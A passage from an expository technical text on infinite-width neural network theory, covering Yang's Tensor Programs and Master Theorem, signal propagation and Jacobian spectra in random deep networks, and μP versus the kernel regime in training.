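The Master Theorem connects the Z's to actual vectors. Its conditions are that

- the entries of each initial matrix are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance σ²/n,
- the initial vectors' coordinates at each neuron come from a fixed joint Gaussian distribution, independently across neurons, and
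- no nonlinearity grows faster than some polynomial.

Then, for any fixed number of vectors h¹, …, hᵏ in the program and any function ψ that grows no faster than a polynomial,

(1/n) Σ_i ψ(h¹_i, …, hᵏ_i) → E[ψ(Z(h¹), …, Z(hᵏ))]

with probability one as n goes to infinity. Choosing ψ(a) = a² gives the mean square from the last example, and ψ(a, b) = ab gives the overlap between two vectors. A ψ that equals 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise gives the share of active neurons in a ReLU layer. The theorem also implies that any fixed number of neurons, followed through the whole program, behave in the limit like independent copies of the same set of Z's.

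The functions don't have to be smooth, so they can include the derivative of ReLU, which jumps from 0 to 1. Programs that compute averages need stricter conditions, because a small error in an average can push a function across a jump. In one of Yang's examples, θ = 1/n, and the function is 1 when θx is nonzero and 0 otherwise. Its average is 1 at every finite width, but substituting the limit θ = 0 gives 0. After a gradient step, a ReLU network's backward pass applies the discontinuous derivative to preactivations that contain computed averages. The network therefore satisfies the conditions in its first backward pass but generally not in later ones. Smooth functions such as tanh avoid this problem.

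The series reached this theorem by gradually allowing more kinds of programs. Yang first laid out the framework in an unpublished 2019 manuscript, then rewrote it in parts because he found it too dense. *Tensor Programs I* (2019) allowed a program to reuse a matrix but not its transpose, which is enough to prove that random networks of nearly any architecture approach Gaussian processes. *Tensor Programs II* (2020) allowed transposes under a restriction that makes the correction zero, and used this to calculate the neural tangent kernel, which measures how a gradient step on one input changes the output on another. *Tensor Programs III* removed the restriction, and *Tensor Programs IIb* (2021) extended the kernel result from initialization to training.

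Yang and Edward Hu then classified the limits that gradient descent can produce in simple networks. Yang and Littwin generalized this work to Adam and similar optimizers, and wrote down the limits for any architecture. They also dropped the requirement that the initial weights be Gaussian. Others have since adapted their language. For example, *μpscaling small models* (2026) modifies it for networks that grow wider partway through training.

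### Why the theorem holds

The proof goes through the program one line at a time. At each matrix multiplication, it holds fixed what the earlier lines have already determined about the matrix and treats the rest as new randomness. This works especially well for Gaussian matrices because, given the results of some linear measurements of a Gaussian matrix, the unmeasured part is still Gaussian and is independent of those results.

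For WᵀWx, the program has computed u = Wx by the time it needs Wᵀu. So we know what W does to x, but nothing about what it does to vectors perpendicular to x. Given this knowledge, W has the same distribution as

u xᵀ/|x|² + W̃ (I − x xᵀ/|x|²)

where W̃ is a new, independent copy of W and I is the identity matrix. The first term sends x to u, as it must, and the second acts only on directions perpendicular to x. Transposing this and multiplying by u gives

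Wᵀu = (|u|²/|x|²) x + (I − x xᵀ/|x|²) W̃ᵀu

The ratio |u|²/|x|² approaches 1, so the first term approaches x. Since W̃ is independent of u, W̃ᵀu is fresh Gaussian noise with variance |u|²/n, which also approaches 1. The factor in front removes one of n directions, which makes no difference in the limit.

A longer program may have multiplied several vectors by W and several others by Wᵀ. The known part of W then turns the next vector into a combination of earlier vectors. The coefficients depend only on averages over neurons, which are already known to converge. The unknown part adds Gaussian noise, whose variance also depends only on such averages. A law of large numbers then extends the theorem to the new line. Yang credits the core idea to Mohsen Bayati and Andrea Montanari, who used it to analyze the signal-recovery algorithms mentioned above.

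The coefficients also involve the inverse of a matrix of overlaps between earlier vectors. This inverse would diverge if some of these vectors became linearly dependent only in the limit. Yang proves that this can't happen in the basic language, because any linear relation between Z's holds exactly between the vectors themselves once n is large enough. Programs with averages can violate this, for instance by multiplying a vector by a number that shrinks like e⁻ⁿ.

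### Recovering the Marchenko-Pastur law

The same calculations give the spectrum of W. If x is standard Gaussian and independent of W, the expected value over x of x·(WᵀW)ᵏx/n is the average k-th power of the eigenvalues of WᵀW. For k = 2 this is the expected mean square of the entries of WᵀWx, because x·(WᵀW)²x = |WᵀWx|². The answer of 2 therefore equals the second moment of the Marchenko-Pastur law for a square matrix, since that law has mean 1 and variance 1.

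Multiplying by W once more gives the third moment. The vector WWᵀWx is the sum of a Gaussian part, whose variance is the mean square of WᵀWx, or 2, and a correction Z(Wx), whose variance is 1. The covariance between them is E[Z(WᵀWx) Z(x)] = 1, so the mean square of WWᵀWx is 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 = 5. The next moment is 14. If every multiplication had used a new independent matrix, all of these mean squares would be 1, as if W stretched all directions equally.

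For a rectangular W with aspect ratio q and entry variance one over the longer side, Yang obtains a rule for all the moments. Writing m_k for the average k-th power of the eigenvalues, with m₁ = 1,

m_k = (1 + q) m_{k−1} + q (m₁m_{k−2} + m₂m_{k−3} + … + m_{k−2}m₁)

The sum in parentheses is empty for k = 2, so m₂ = 1 + q, and then m₃ = 1 + 3q + q². Yang checks that the moments of the Marchenko-Pastur law satisfy the same rule. Those moments determine the law completely, so the eigenvalue distribution must converge to it.

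Mathematicians have known this result for decades and usually prove it by expanding the powers of WᵀW into products of entries and counting the products that do not vanish in the limit. The new proof is useful because it still works when nonlinear functions come between the multiplications. The expansion fails in that case, but a program can include the functions as extra lines. Yang uses this to prove that a random network's weights are asymptotically free from its activations, where freeness is the matrix counterpart of independence.

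### What averages leave out

Changing a fixed number of neurons has no effect on an average over n neurons in the limit (unless the changes grow with n), so the theorem is poorly suited to describing a circuit of a few particular neurons. Changing a fixed number of singular values likewise has no effect on an average over all of them. In a layer of width 4,096, one eigenvalue of 9 adds only about 0.02 to a second moment of 2. Higher powers increase a large eigenvalue's share of the average, but the power has to grow with log n for the eigenvalue to stand out in the limit. The program would then get longer as the network got wider, and the theorem only covers programs of fixed length.

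A program can still follow the effect of a single direction if that direction is one of its own vectors. The update c δ₂x₁ᵀ/n changes only one of the n directions of W₂, so it doesn't affect the limiting moments. But if c stays fixed as the width grows, the update's singular value is comparable to those of the random matrix, and the term cθδ₂ gives the update's effect on the next activations. This is an important advantage over studying the bulk of a spectrum. The rules do require knowing the training computation from the initial weights onward, so they can't be applied to a trained matrix of unknown history.

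Some quantities in real networks are sums that the theorem doesn't cover because they aren't averages. A transformer's attention layer compares two tokens by taking the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. At initialization this is a sum of n random terms with mean zero, so its typical size is √n. Dividing it by n gives an average that goes to zero, as the theorem predicts, but then the attention weights no longer depend on how similar the tokens are. Standard transformers divide by √n instead, so the score stays random at any width. Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi extended the theory to this case in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (2025) and found that a single layer's outputs are Gaussian given the scores but not Gaussian overall.

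The Master Theorem also gives no estimate of the error at a particular width. In *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs*, Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2026) prove a bound on this error proportional to one over the square root of the width, so making every hidden layer four times as wide halves the bound. Their result covers random networks whose programs never use a transposed matrix and whose nonlinearities have bounded slope, so it applies to forward passes, including those that reuse weights, but not to backpropagation or training. The constant in the bound depends on the program, so we can't use the bound alone to determine how wide a network of a given depth must be to keep the error small.

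The framework also assumes a fixed training dataset, as *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) specifies. Developers usually train larger models on more data and for more steps, a case the theorem does not cover.

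## Signals and spectra in deep networks with random weights

A forward pass through an untrained network is the simplest case for the rules of Tensor Programs. It uses no transposed matrices, so all the corrections are zero and every layer's preactivations are Gaussian in the large-width limit. Whether information about the input reaches the last layer then depends on the variance of the preactivations and their correlation across different inputs. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues derived rules for both in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016), before Tensor Programs existed.

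### Signals that grow, die or persist

Suppose the weights have variance σ²/n and the biases have variance σ_b². The variance K_l of the preactivations in layer l is then σ² times the average squared activation of the previous layer, plus σ_b². In a wide network, with z a standard Gaussian, this becomes

K_l = σ² E[φ(√K_{l−1} z)²] + σ_b²

ReLU sets half the preactivations to zero, so without biases K_l = σ²K_{l−1}/2. With σ² = 1, the variance shrinks by a factor of about a million over 20 layers. With σ² = 4 it grows by the same factor, and only σ² = 2 keeps it constant. In a tanh network, the variance can't grow without bound because the activations stay between −1 and 1. Without biases, K_l decays to zero if σ² is below 1 and settles at a positive value K* if σ² is above 1. In simulations with 1,000 neurons per layer, Poole and colleagues found that this convergence often took only four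 layers.

The network must also keep different inputs apart. Once two inputs have both reached K*, the correlation r_l between their preactivations follows

r_l = (σ² E[φ(√K* z₁) φ(√K* z₂)] + σ_b²) / K*

where z₁ and z₂ are standard Gaussians with correlation r_{l−1}. Identical inputs stay identical, so r = 1 is always a fixed point. What happens to nearly identical inputs depends on the slope of this map at r = 1:

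χ = σ² E[φ′(√K* z)²]

This slope is also the average factor by which a layer multiplies the squared length of a small change in its input. If χ is below 1, small differences die out and the network ends up giving much the same output for all inputs. If χ is above 1, small differences grow until very similar inputs give largely unrelated outputs. Physicists call these the ordered and chaotic phases, and they call the boundary at χ = 1 the edge of chaos.

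At the boundary, correlations still drift, but slowly. For example, in a ReLU network with σ² = 2, if the preactivations of two inputs are uncorrelated in one layer, their correlation is 0.32 in the next layer and 0.87 after ten layers.

*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) showed that gradients follow the same rule in reverse. Backpropagation through each layer multiplies the mean squared gradient by χ, so gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. The derivation treated the backward weights as independent of the forward ones, an assumption Yang later justified. In random networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons, the measured gradients changed exponentially with depth, at close to the predicted rate.

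Away from the boundary, r_l approaches its limit like e^(−l/ξ), which defines a depth scale ξ. In the ordered phase ξ = −1/ln χ, so χ = 0.9 gives about 9.5 layers. Schoenholz and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that training worked up to a depth of about 6ξ, or 57 layers for χ = 0.9. They had no explanation for the factor of 6.

They also tested whether stable gradients are enough for training, using dropout, which switches off random activations during training. Dropout makes two copies of the same input drift apart, so ξ is finite for every choice of σ and σ_b, though gradients can still keep a stable size. With even 1% dropout, networks deeper than about 100 layers failed to train, roughly as predicted from ξ. Stable gradients are therefore not enough if the network loses the relationships between inputs.

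### Freeness

χ is the squared gain of one layer averaged over directions, and after L layers the average is χ^L. Even if χ = 1, perturbations in some directions may grow enormously while others vanish. To find the individual gains we need the spectrum of a product of matrices, which generally depends on how their singular directions line up. Freeness is a condition under which the spectra of the individual matrices determine the spectrum of the product.

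Write tr for the trace divided by n, which is the average eigenvalue. Two large symmetric matrices A and B are asymptotically free if

tr[p₁(A) p₂(B) p₃(A) p₄(B) …] → 0

for all polynomials p₁, p₂, … whose own averages tr[p₁(A)], tr[p₂(B)], … are zero. Intuitively, the eigenvectors of A have no preferred position relative to those of B. Subtracting the averages from A and B and applying the definition gives

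tr(AB) = tr(A) tr(B)
tr(ABAB) = tr(A²) tr(B)² + tr(A)² tr(B²) − tr(A)² tr(B)²

If both matrices have average eigenvalue 1, the second formula implies that the variance of the eigenvalues of AB is the sum of the variances for A and B. If A and B instead had the same eigenvectors and their eigenvalues were paired at random, tr(ABAB) would have the larger value tr(A²) tr(B²).

Free multiplicative convolution is the operation that combines the spectra of free matrices A and B, with nonnegative eigenvalues, into the spectrum of AB. Its main tool is the S-transform. For a spectrum with moments m₁, m₂, …, let M(z) = m₁/z + m₂/z² + … and let M⁻¹ be the inverse function. The S-transform is

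S(w) = (1 + w) / (w M⁻¹(w))

and the S-transform of AB is S_A(w) S_B(w). We can therefore handle a product of many layers by multiplying ordinary functions.

### The Jacobian of an untrained network

The input-output Jacobian J contains the derivatives of the last layer's activations with respect to the input. By the chain rule,

J = D_L W_L ⋯ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁

where D_l is a diagonal matrix with the slopes φ′(h_l) on its diagonal. The singular values of J are the network's gains for small changes to the input. Backpropagation multiplies by Jᵀ, so they are also the gains for error signals. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, used freeness to compute their distribution in wide networks whose layers all have the same width.

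In a linear network with Gaussian weights and σ² = 1, the eigenvalues of each WᵀW follow the Marchenko-Pastur law for square matrices, which has mean 1 and variance 1. The variances add across L layers, so the eigenvalues of JJᵀ have mean 1, variance L and second moment L + 1. If the layers instead shared singular directions with randomly paired gains, the second moment at L = 10 would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rather than 11.

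The S-transform also gives the upper edge. It is 1/(1 + w) for one layer and 1/(1 + w)^L for all of them, so

M⁻¹(w) = (1 + w)^(L+1) / w

Above the spectrum, M(z) falls steadily as z increases, and the edge is the point where M⁻¹ stops decreasing. This happens at w = 1/L, where

λ_max = (L + 1)^(L+1) / L^L

The largest squared singular value is 4 for one layer, which is the Marchenko-Pastur edge. For ten layers it is about 28.5, which corresponds to a gain of 5.3, and for very deep networks it grows like 2.72L, where L is the number of layers.

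Since the mean stays at 1, most of the other eigenvalues must be small. For a large square Gaussian matrix W, the geometric mean of the eigenvalues of WᵀW is 1/e. Determinants multiply, so for ten layers the geometric mean is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005. A random error signal keeps its squared length on average only because a few strongly amplified directions offset the shrinkage in the rest.

If the weight matrices are orthogonal instead, their product is also orthogonal, so every gain equals 1 at any depth. Pennington and colleagues call a network dynamically isometric if all its gains stay near 1.

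Nonlinearities also add to the spread. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2018) derived a formula for this spread for any φ at χ = 1 in *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks*. Each layer adds two terms: the variance of the eigenvalues of WᵀW (rescaled to mean 1), and the variance of the squared slopes φ′(h)² divided by the square of their mean. For hard tanh, which equals its input between −1 and 1 and is flat outside, the second term depends on the fraction p of neurons whose inputs fall between −1 and 1.

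| Nonlinearity | Variance of the eigenvalues of JJᵀ, Gaussian weights | Orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | L | 0 |
| ReLU | 2L | L |
| Hard tanh | L/p | L(1/p − 1) |

ReLU removes the advantage of orthogonal weights, since half its slopes are zero whatever the size of the weights. Hard tanh preserves the advantage if p is close to 1. To keep the variance near 1 in a 100-layer network, p must be about 99%, so the network starts out almost linear.

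In the 2017 experiments, Pennington and colleagues trained 200-layer networks of width 400 on CIFAR-10. The networks whose largest initial gain was closest to 1 learned fastest with every optimizer they tried, and isometric networks learned orders of magnitude faster than the others. Yang cites later work that used the same idea to train networks with up to 10,000 layers. These results measure how fast networks learn from a given initialization, so they don't imply that the gains stay near 1 after training.

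### The Free Independence Principle

The Jacobian calculations assumed that all the weight matrices and slope matrices are free from each other. This is far from obvious, because D₂ has entries φ′(W₂x₁) and so depends on W₂, the matrix it multiplies. The predictions matched simulations at width 1,000, but nobody had proved the assumption.

Yang's Free Independence Principle, which follows from the Master Theorem, proves it under the same conditions. As the width grows, every weight matrix, together with its transpose, becomes free from all diagonal matrices built by applying bounded functions to the program's vectors. This covers ReLU and tanh, since their slopes are bounded. The conditioning argument behind the Master Theorem suggests why the dependence is harmless. D₂ depends on W₂ only through the vector W₂x₁, which gives the action of W₂ on just one of n directions.

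The earlier formula for the Jacobian of a plain network then follows rigorously. Yang takes the Jacobian of the last hidden layer with respect to the first, because the input dimension stays fixed as the width grows. The principle also covers convolutional, recurrent and residual networks, some of which use the same matrix repeatedly. Their Jacobians are sums and products of free matrices, though computing the spectrum may require more general tools than the S-transform.

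The principle applies only to random weights, and training breaks the freeness between layers. Even at initialization, it determines the distribution of the gains but doesn't track individual ones. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) notes that mean-field work of this kind doesn't track ordered singular values or how they separate at finite depth. The paper instead studies products of gated matrices without assuming infinite width.

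### Spectra of activations and the neural tangent kernel

The rule for r_l describes any fixed number of inputs. In the proportional limit, where the number of examples P grows with the width, small errors in their similarities also change the spectrum. Pennington and Worah, in *Nonlinear random matrix theory for deep learning*, calculated this effect for one random layer. They multiplied a data matrix of independent Gaussian entries by random weights and applied a function f to each entry of the result. If the preactivations have variance 1 and f(z) has mean zero, the spectrum of the activations' Gram matrix depends on f only through

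η = E[f(z)²]  and  ζ = (E[f′(z)])²

The number η is the variance of the activations, and ζ is the part of that variance that the best linear fit to f accounts for. For ReLU shifted to have mean zero, ζ is about 73% of η.

A short calculation suggests why the bulk spectrum depends on f only through η and ζ. For two preactivations with correlation r, the expected product of the activations is ζr plus terms of order r² and higher. Random inputs in n dimensions typically have correlations of order 1/√n, so these terms are of order 1/n or smaller, too small to change the bulk. The layer therefore has the same bulk spectrum as a linear layer plus independent noise of variance η − ζ.

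For linear f there is no noise, and the spectrum is that of a product of two Gaussian matrices. If ζ = 0, as for f(z) = z² − 1, only the noise remains and the spectrum is exactly Marchenko-Pastur. Pennington and Worah found that a large ratio η/ζ helps a random layer memorize data, and suggested that functions with ζ = 0 might improve early training. However, z² − 1 turns a correlation of 0.1 between two inputs into 0.01, so the layer shrinks weak similarities that a classifier may need.

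Fan and Wang, in *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel for Linear-Width*, extended the theory to any fixed number of layers. Their inputs can be correlated across pixels or other coordinates, as long as different examples are nearly orthogonal. They use smooth activation functions, scaled so that the activations have mean zero and mean square 1. Let X_l be the matrix of layer l's activations divided by √n, with one column per example, and let b = E[φ′(z)]. Passing through a layer changes the spectrum of the P × P Gram matrix XᵀX in two steps:

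- Every eigenvalue λ becomes b²λ + 1 − b².
- The result undergoes free multiplicative convolution with a Marchenko-Pastur law of mean 1 and variance P/n.

For inputs of length 1, the eigenvalues have mean 1 throughout and their variances add in the second step, so

Var_l = b⁴ Var_{l−1} + P/n

In the infinite-width limit, P/n is zero, and a nonlinear network pulls all the eigenvalues toward 1. In the proportional limit, their variance instead approaches (P/n)/(1 − b⁴). For tanh with this scaling, b² is about 0.93, so a deep network with four neurons per example (P/n = 1/4) has a variance of about 1.9.

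The NTK has one row and column per example as well. Fan and Wang showed that its limiting spectrum at initialization is the same as that of

c₊ I + X_LᵀX_L + Σ_{l<L} b^(2(L−l)) X_lᵀX_l

where the sum starts with the input layer, l = 0. The constant c₊ is the sum of a^(L−l) − b^(2(L−l)) over the same layers, with a = E[φ′(z)²]. It is positive for any nonlinear φ and raises the whole bulk. Gradient descent initially reduces the training error along each eigenvector at a rate proportional to the eigenvalue, so c₊ sets a minimum rate for nearly all of them. These predictions agreed with the spectra that Fan and Wang computed for synthetic data and CIFAR-10 images.

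### When depth grows with width

All these limits keep the number of layers fixed, but small errors at finite width accumulate with depth. In a linear network with weights of variance 1/n, each layer multiplies the squared length of the signal by the average of n independent squared standard Gaussians, which has mean 1 and variance 2/n. These factors are independent, so the logarithm of their product over L layers has mean close to −L/n and variance close to 2L/n.

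For 100 layers of width 1,000, the logarithm of the squared length has a variance of 0.2. The infinite-width theory predicts that the squared length stays the same, but in 95% of such networks it ends between 0.38 and 2.2 times its initial value. At width 100 the variance is about 2, and the typical network shrinks the squared length to 0.37 of its initial value, although the average over networks is still 1. The variance is larger for ReLU layers with σ² = 2, at 5/n per layer instead of 2/n.

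*Feature Learning in the Proportional Depth-Width Limit*, a talk by Li on joint work with Boris Hanin and Lorenzo Noci, takes depth L and width n to infinity together with L/n fixed. The squared length and the similarities between inputs remain random in this limit and follow a stochastic differential equation in which depth acts as time.

An ordinary ReLU doesn't work in this limit because it pushes correlations toward 1 at every layer, and the inputs become indistinguishable over a number of layers proportional to n. The activation function must therefore get closer to linear as n grows. One choice is a ReLU-like function with slopes 1 + c₊/√n for positive inputs and 1 + c₋/√n for negative ones, where c₊ and c₋ are now fixed constants. Each layer then changes the correlations by an amount of order 1/n, comparable to the variance of the random fluctuations. Li and colleagues made a similar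 adjustment in transformers, where it prevented gradients from vanishing with depth.

The number of examples can grow too. Li announces a theorem, from a paper still in preparation, for linear networks in which LP/n approaches a fixed number τ. If the inputs are orthogonal, the spectrum of the activations' Gram matrix approaches the free log-normal distribution. The S-transform makes this plausible. Each layer contributes a factor of 1/(1 + Pw/n), so the product over L layers is (1 + τw/L)^(−L), which approaches e^(−τw). With τ = 1, the eigenvalues have mean 1 and variance 1, like those of a square Marchenko-Pastur matrix, but the upper edge is at about 4.9 instead of 4. Depth alone can therefore make the spectrum of the activations depart from the Marchenko-Pastur law before any training.

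Li also derives equations for the first training step. In Li's parametrization, if the learning rate shrinks like 1/L, the output changes by a stable amount and the similarities between inputs change by an amount that doesn't vanish in the limit. Individual neurons change less than μP requires, so Li suggests defining feature learning by changes in the similarities instead. Li expects the method to extend to any fixed number of steps but hasn't yet derived the equations for more than one.

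## Two infinite-width limits of training

In the infinite-width limit, training either leaves a network's hidden activations unchanged or changes them by a nonzero amount, depending on how the initial weights and learning rates scale with width. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) proves that every stable limit in which the network learns anything is one of these two types. The theorem covers fully connected networks trained for a fixed number of steps.

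### Three exponents

A programmer can scale three things with the width n: a constant multiplier in front of each weight matrix, the size of the initial weights and the learning rate. Yang and Hu make each of them a power of n:

W_l = n^(−a_l) w_l
initial standard deviation of the entries of w_l = n^(−b_l)
learning rate = η n^(−c)

Here w_l contains the numbers that training adjusts. They call any choice of these exponents an abc-parametrization.

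The multiplier scales the gradient with respect to w_l by n^(−a_l), then scales the effect of the resulting update on W_l by the same factor, so W_l has an effective learning rate of η n^(−c−2a_l). The entries of W_l start at size n^(−a_l−b_l). If we add θ to every a_l and subtract θ from every b_l and 2θ from c, neither the initial size nor the effective learning rate changes, so different parametrizations can train identical networks.

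The table converts three common choices into these effective quantities, leaving out constants.

| | Standard, with learning rate 1/n | Neural tangent | μP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer: initial entries | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First layer: learning rate | 1/n | 1 | n |
| Hidden layers: initial entries | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/√n |
| Hidden layers: learning rate | 1/n | 1/n | 1 |
| Output layer: initial entries | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/n |
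| Output layer: learning rate | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n |

### The effect of one gradient step

Suppose a network takes a gradient step on one example, and consider the square weight matrix W between two hidden layers. Let x be the activations that enter W, with entries of order 1, and let the entries of δ have size d. If the effective learning rate is η_l and x̄ is the layer's input in the next forward pass, the step changes the preactivations by

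ΔW x̄ = −η_l (x·x̄) δ

The activations x and x̄ are usually correlated, so their dot product is of order n, and each preactivation changes by about η_l n d.

Backpropagation through random hidden layers preserves the typical entry size, so d is about the size of a typical output weight. The signs of δ match those of the output weights once we account for the layers in between. The n changes add up in the output instead of canceling, so the output changes by about n · d · (η_l n d) = η_l n² d².

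With standard initial weights, d = 1/√n, so the output changes by η_l n. If the learning rate is constant, this change grows without bound as the width increases. Reducing the learning rate to 1/n keeps the output change bounded, but each preactivation then changes by only 1/√n, which is about 1/64 at width 4,096 and zero in the infinite-width limit.

For both the preactivations and the output to change by an amount of order 1, we need η_l n d = 1 and η_l n² d² = 1. The only solution is d = 1/n and η_l = 1, the μP values for hidden layers. The output weights must therefore be √n times smaller than usual.

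The network's initial output is therefore a sum of n terms of size 1/n with random signs, so it vanishes as the width n grows. Yang and Hu prove that this happens in every feature learning limit of this kind.

The first layer needs its own learning rate because its input has a fixed length, so x₀·x₀ doesn't grow with n. If we shrink only the output weights, we keep the standard first layer and train every layer at a constant learning rate. The hidden layers then learn features, but the first layer's preactivations change by just 1/n, so that layer is effectively frozen in the limit. μP compensates by raising the first layer's learning rate to n. For networks with a single hidden layer, the result is equivalent to the "mean-field" limit that several groups had already studied.

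### The Dynamical Dichotomy

Yang and Hu call a parametrization stable if the activations start at order 1 and neither they nor the output blow up with width during training. They call it nontrivial if training changes the output at all in the limit. For a network with L hidden layers, the activations of the last hidden layer change by about n^(−r), where

r = min(a_{L+1} + b_{L+1}, 2a_{L+1} + c) + c − 1 + min_l [2a_l + 1(l = 1)]

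The first minimum gives the size of δ, which depends on the larger of the initial output weights and their updates. The second minimum picks the hidden layer whose update has the largest effect. The term 1(l = 1) equals 1 for the first layer and 0 for the others. The formula gives r = 1/2 for the standard and neural tangent parametrizations and r = 0 for μP. Training would be unstable if r were negative.

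According to the Dynamical Dichotomy theorem, every stable and nontrivial abc-parametrization belongs to exactly one of two regimes:

- If r = 0, it allows feature learning. There are training runs in which the last hidden layer's activations change by an amount that doesn't vanish with width.
- If r > 0, it is in the kernel regime. A step on an input x′ with label y′ changes the output on any input x according to f_{t+1}(x) = f_t(x) − η K(x, x′) ℓ′(f_t(x′), y′), where ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output and the function K stays fixed throughout training.

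In the neural tangent parametrization, K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). There is no intermediate limit. A parametrization with r = 0.1 approaches the kernel regime more slowly, but its infinite-width limit is still in that regime.

The proof assumes that φ is tanh or a smooth approximation of ReLU. Yang and Hu expect the result to hold for most nonlinearities, but some condition on φ is necessary. For example, a linear network with one hidden layer that trains only its first layer is in both regimes, because its activations change but its output still follows a fixed kernel.

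A slightly larger example shows how the regimes differ. Take a linear network with one hidden layer, one input and one output, and train both layers with μP. In the infinite-width limit, the entries of each layer are combinations of the same two independent Gaussians, with coefficients (A, B) for the output weights (multiplied by n) and (C, D) for the first layer. Initially (A, B) = (1, 0) and (C, D) = (0, 1). For the input 1, the output is f = AC + BD. With the loss ½(f − y)², each step simultaneously updates

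(A, B) → (A, B) − η(f − y)(C, D)
(C, D) → (C, D) − η(f − y)(A, B)

For a target of y = 4 and η = 0.1, the μP network's output goes from 0 to 0.80 and then to 1.62. A kernel-regime network that starts from the same output also reaches 0.80 on the first step, but only 1.44 on the second. Its kernel stays at 2, while the corresponding quantity in the μP network, A² + B² + C² + D², rises to 2.32 after the first step, which makes the second step more effective.

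In the kernel regime, training also leaves the similarities between hidden activations unchanged. If we pretrain such a network, discard its output layer and train a new one for another task, the result is the same as if the hidden layers were random. Yang and Hu consider this a "fatal weakness" of the NTK as a model of real networks, since pretraining helps in practice.

Finite networks don't have to follow either limit closely. A standard network of ordinary width learns features, and the theorem implies only that feature learning fades as the network gets wider. The scale of the output also affects how much the weights change. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the three directions it had to learn. With a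 multiplier of 30, the weights barely moved even though the loss fell.

### Why small entries can have a large effect

The size of a matrix's entries doesn't determine how strongly the matrix acts on a vector. In μP, for example, the initial entries of a square hidden layer of width 4,096 are typically about 1/64. The update η δxᵀ from one step on one example has entries of about 1/4,096, 64 times smaller.

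However, the vector δ has length 1/64 and x has length 64, so the update's only nonzero singular value is about 1. The initial matrix has singular values between 0 and 2. Multiplying x by either matrix produces vectors of comparable length. Each preactivation is a sum of 4,096 terms. With the initial matrix, the terms have random signs and mostly cancel. With the update, the terms all have the same sign, so 4,096 terms of size 1/4,096 add up to about 1.

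This depends on the arrangement of the entries. If the update's entries had random signs, its largest singular value would be about 1/32. The update also has little effect on activations uncorrelated with x, changing their preactivations by only about 1/64.

Yang, Simon and Bernstein turned this observation into a general rule in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023). The spectral norm of a matrix is its largest singular value. For a layer with n_in inputs and n_out outputs, both the initial matrix and its update should have a spectral norm of order

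√(n_out / n_in)

If the entries of a layer's input and output are of order 1, the vectors have lengths of about √n_in and √n_out, so the layer needs a gain of √(n_out/n_in). This is 1 for a square hidden layer and 1/√n for a layer with n inputs and a single output, which μP achieves with output weights of size 1/n. Standard output weights have a spectral norm of about 1, which is too large once training aligns the activations with them.

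In the neural tangent parametrization, the same update would have entries of about 1/262,144 and a singular value of 1/64. A matrix's singular values can't move by more than the spectral norm of the total change, so after a fixed number of steps the spectrum of a wide hidden layer in the kernel regime must be almost the same as at initialization. The outliers that Thamm and colleagues found in hidden layers of width 512 are hard to reconcile with this, although small changes can add up over a long training run. μP updates are large enough to push singular values out of the bulk in a few steps.

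### Early tests of the feature learning limit

Yang and Hu first checked that the limit describes finite networks. They calculated the loss of infinitely wide μP networks with linear and quadratic activation functions, and compared it with the loss of networks of width 1,024 and 4,096, averaged over 100 random initializations. The losses agreed, though the quadratic networks approached the limit more slowly as width increased. The runs lasted only a few steps because the exact calculation quickly becomes impractical. Even for a polynomial activation function, the degree of the polynomials in the calculation doubles with every step.

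For longer runs they used linear networks with one hidden layer, whose whole limit can be tracked with a few coefficients, as in the example above. They trained them on Word2Vec, an early method for learning a vector for each word from the words around it. They used two extracts from Wikipedia as training text, text8 and the larger fil9, and tested the vectors on analogies such as "man is to woman as what is to queen?"

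| Network | Accuracy, text8 | Accuracy, fil9 |
|---|---|---|
| μP, width 256 | 41.58% | 54.24% |
| μP, width 1,024 | 42.56% | 55.69% |
| μP, infinite width | 43.31% | 56.45% |
| Kernel limit | 0% | 0% |

The kernel limit was certain to fail because its word vectors stay random, so its answers are effectively guesses from a vocabulary of at least 71,291 words. The more informative result is that the finite networks steadily approach the μP limit.

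The kernel limit had a better chance of doing well on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. After a pretraining phase meant to make quick learning possible, the networks saw one example each of five new characters and had to classify further examples. The pretrained output layer carries over to this task, so the kernel limit can benefit from pretraining. The μP limit of a linear network still clearly outperformed it, even when the kernel came from a ReLU network, so learned features helped more on this task than a nonlinearity did.

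### Adam

Yang and Littwin show that the same dichotomy holds for Adam and other optimizers that process gradients entry by entry. A kernel regime still exists, even though Adam takes equally large steps however small the gradient is. In this regime, the change in the output depends only on the current outputs and not on the hidden activations, but it is no longer proportional to the derivative of the loss.

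With Adam, if every entry of a hidden matrix changes by ±η_l, with signs that match the activations, each preactivation changes by about η_l n. Feature learning therefore requires a learning rate proportional to 1/n in the hidden layers. For example, if 0.004 works best for the hidden layers at width 256, the rule gives 0.00025 at width 4,096. In the first layer, the number of inputs doesn't grow with the width, so the learning rate should stay constant.

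The μP learning rate for hidden layers does not depend on the width n under plain gradient descent but is proportional to 1/n under Adam. In μP, the entries of the gradient shrink like 1/n. Adam removes that factor, so the learning rate has to supply it.

### Tuning a small model to train a large one

μP is useful in practice because settings tuned on a small model should also work on a large one. Yang and Hu saw an early sign of this in ReLU networks with two hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10. The largest usable learning rate fell as one over the width in the standard parametrization but stayed constant in μP. Simon and colleagues similarly show that for transformers trained on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, the best learning rate falls with width in the standard parametrization and hardly changes in μP.

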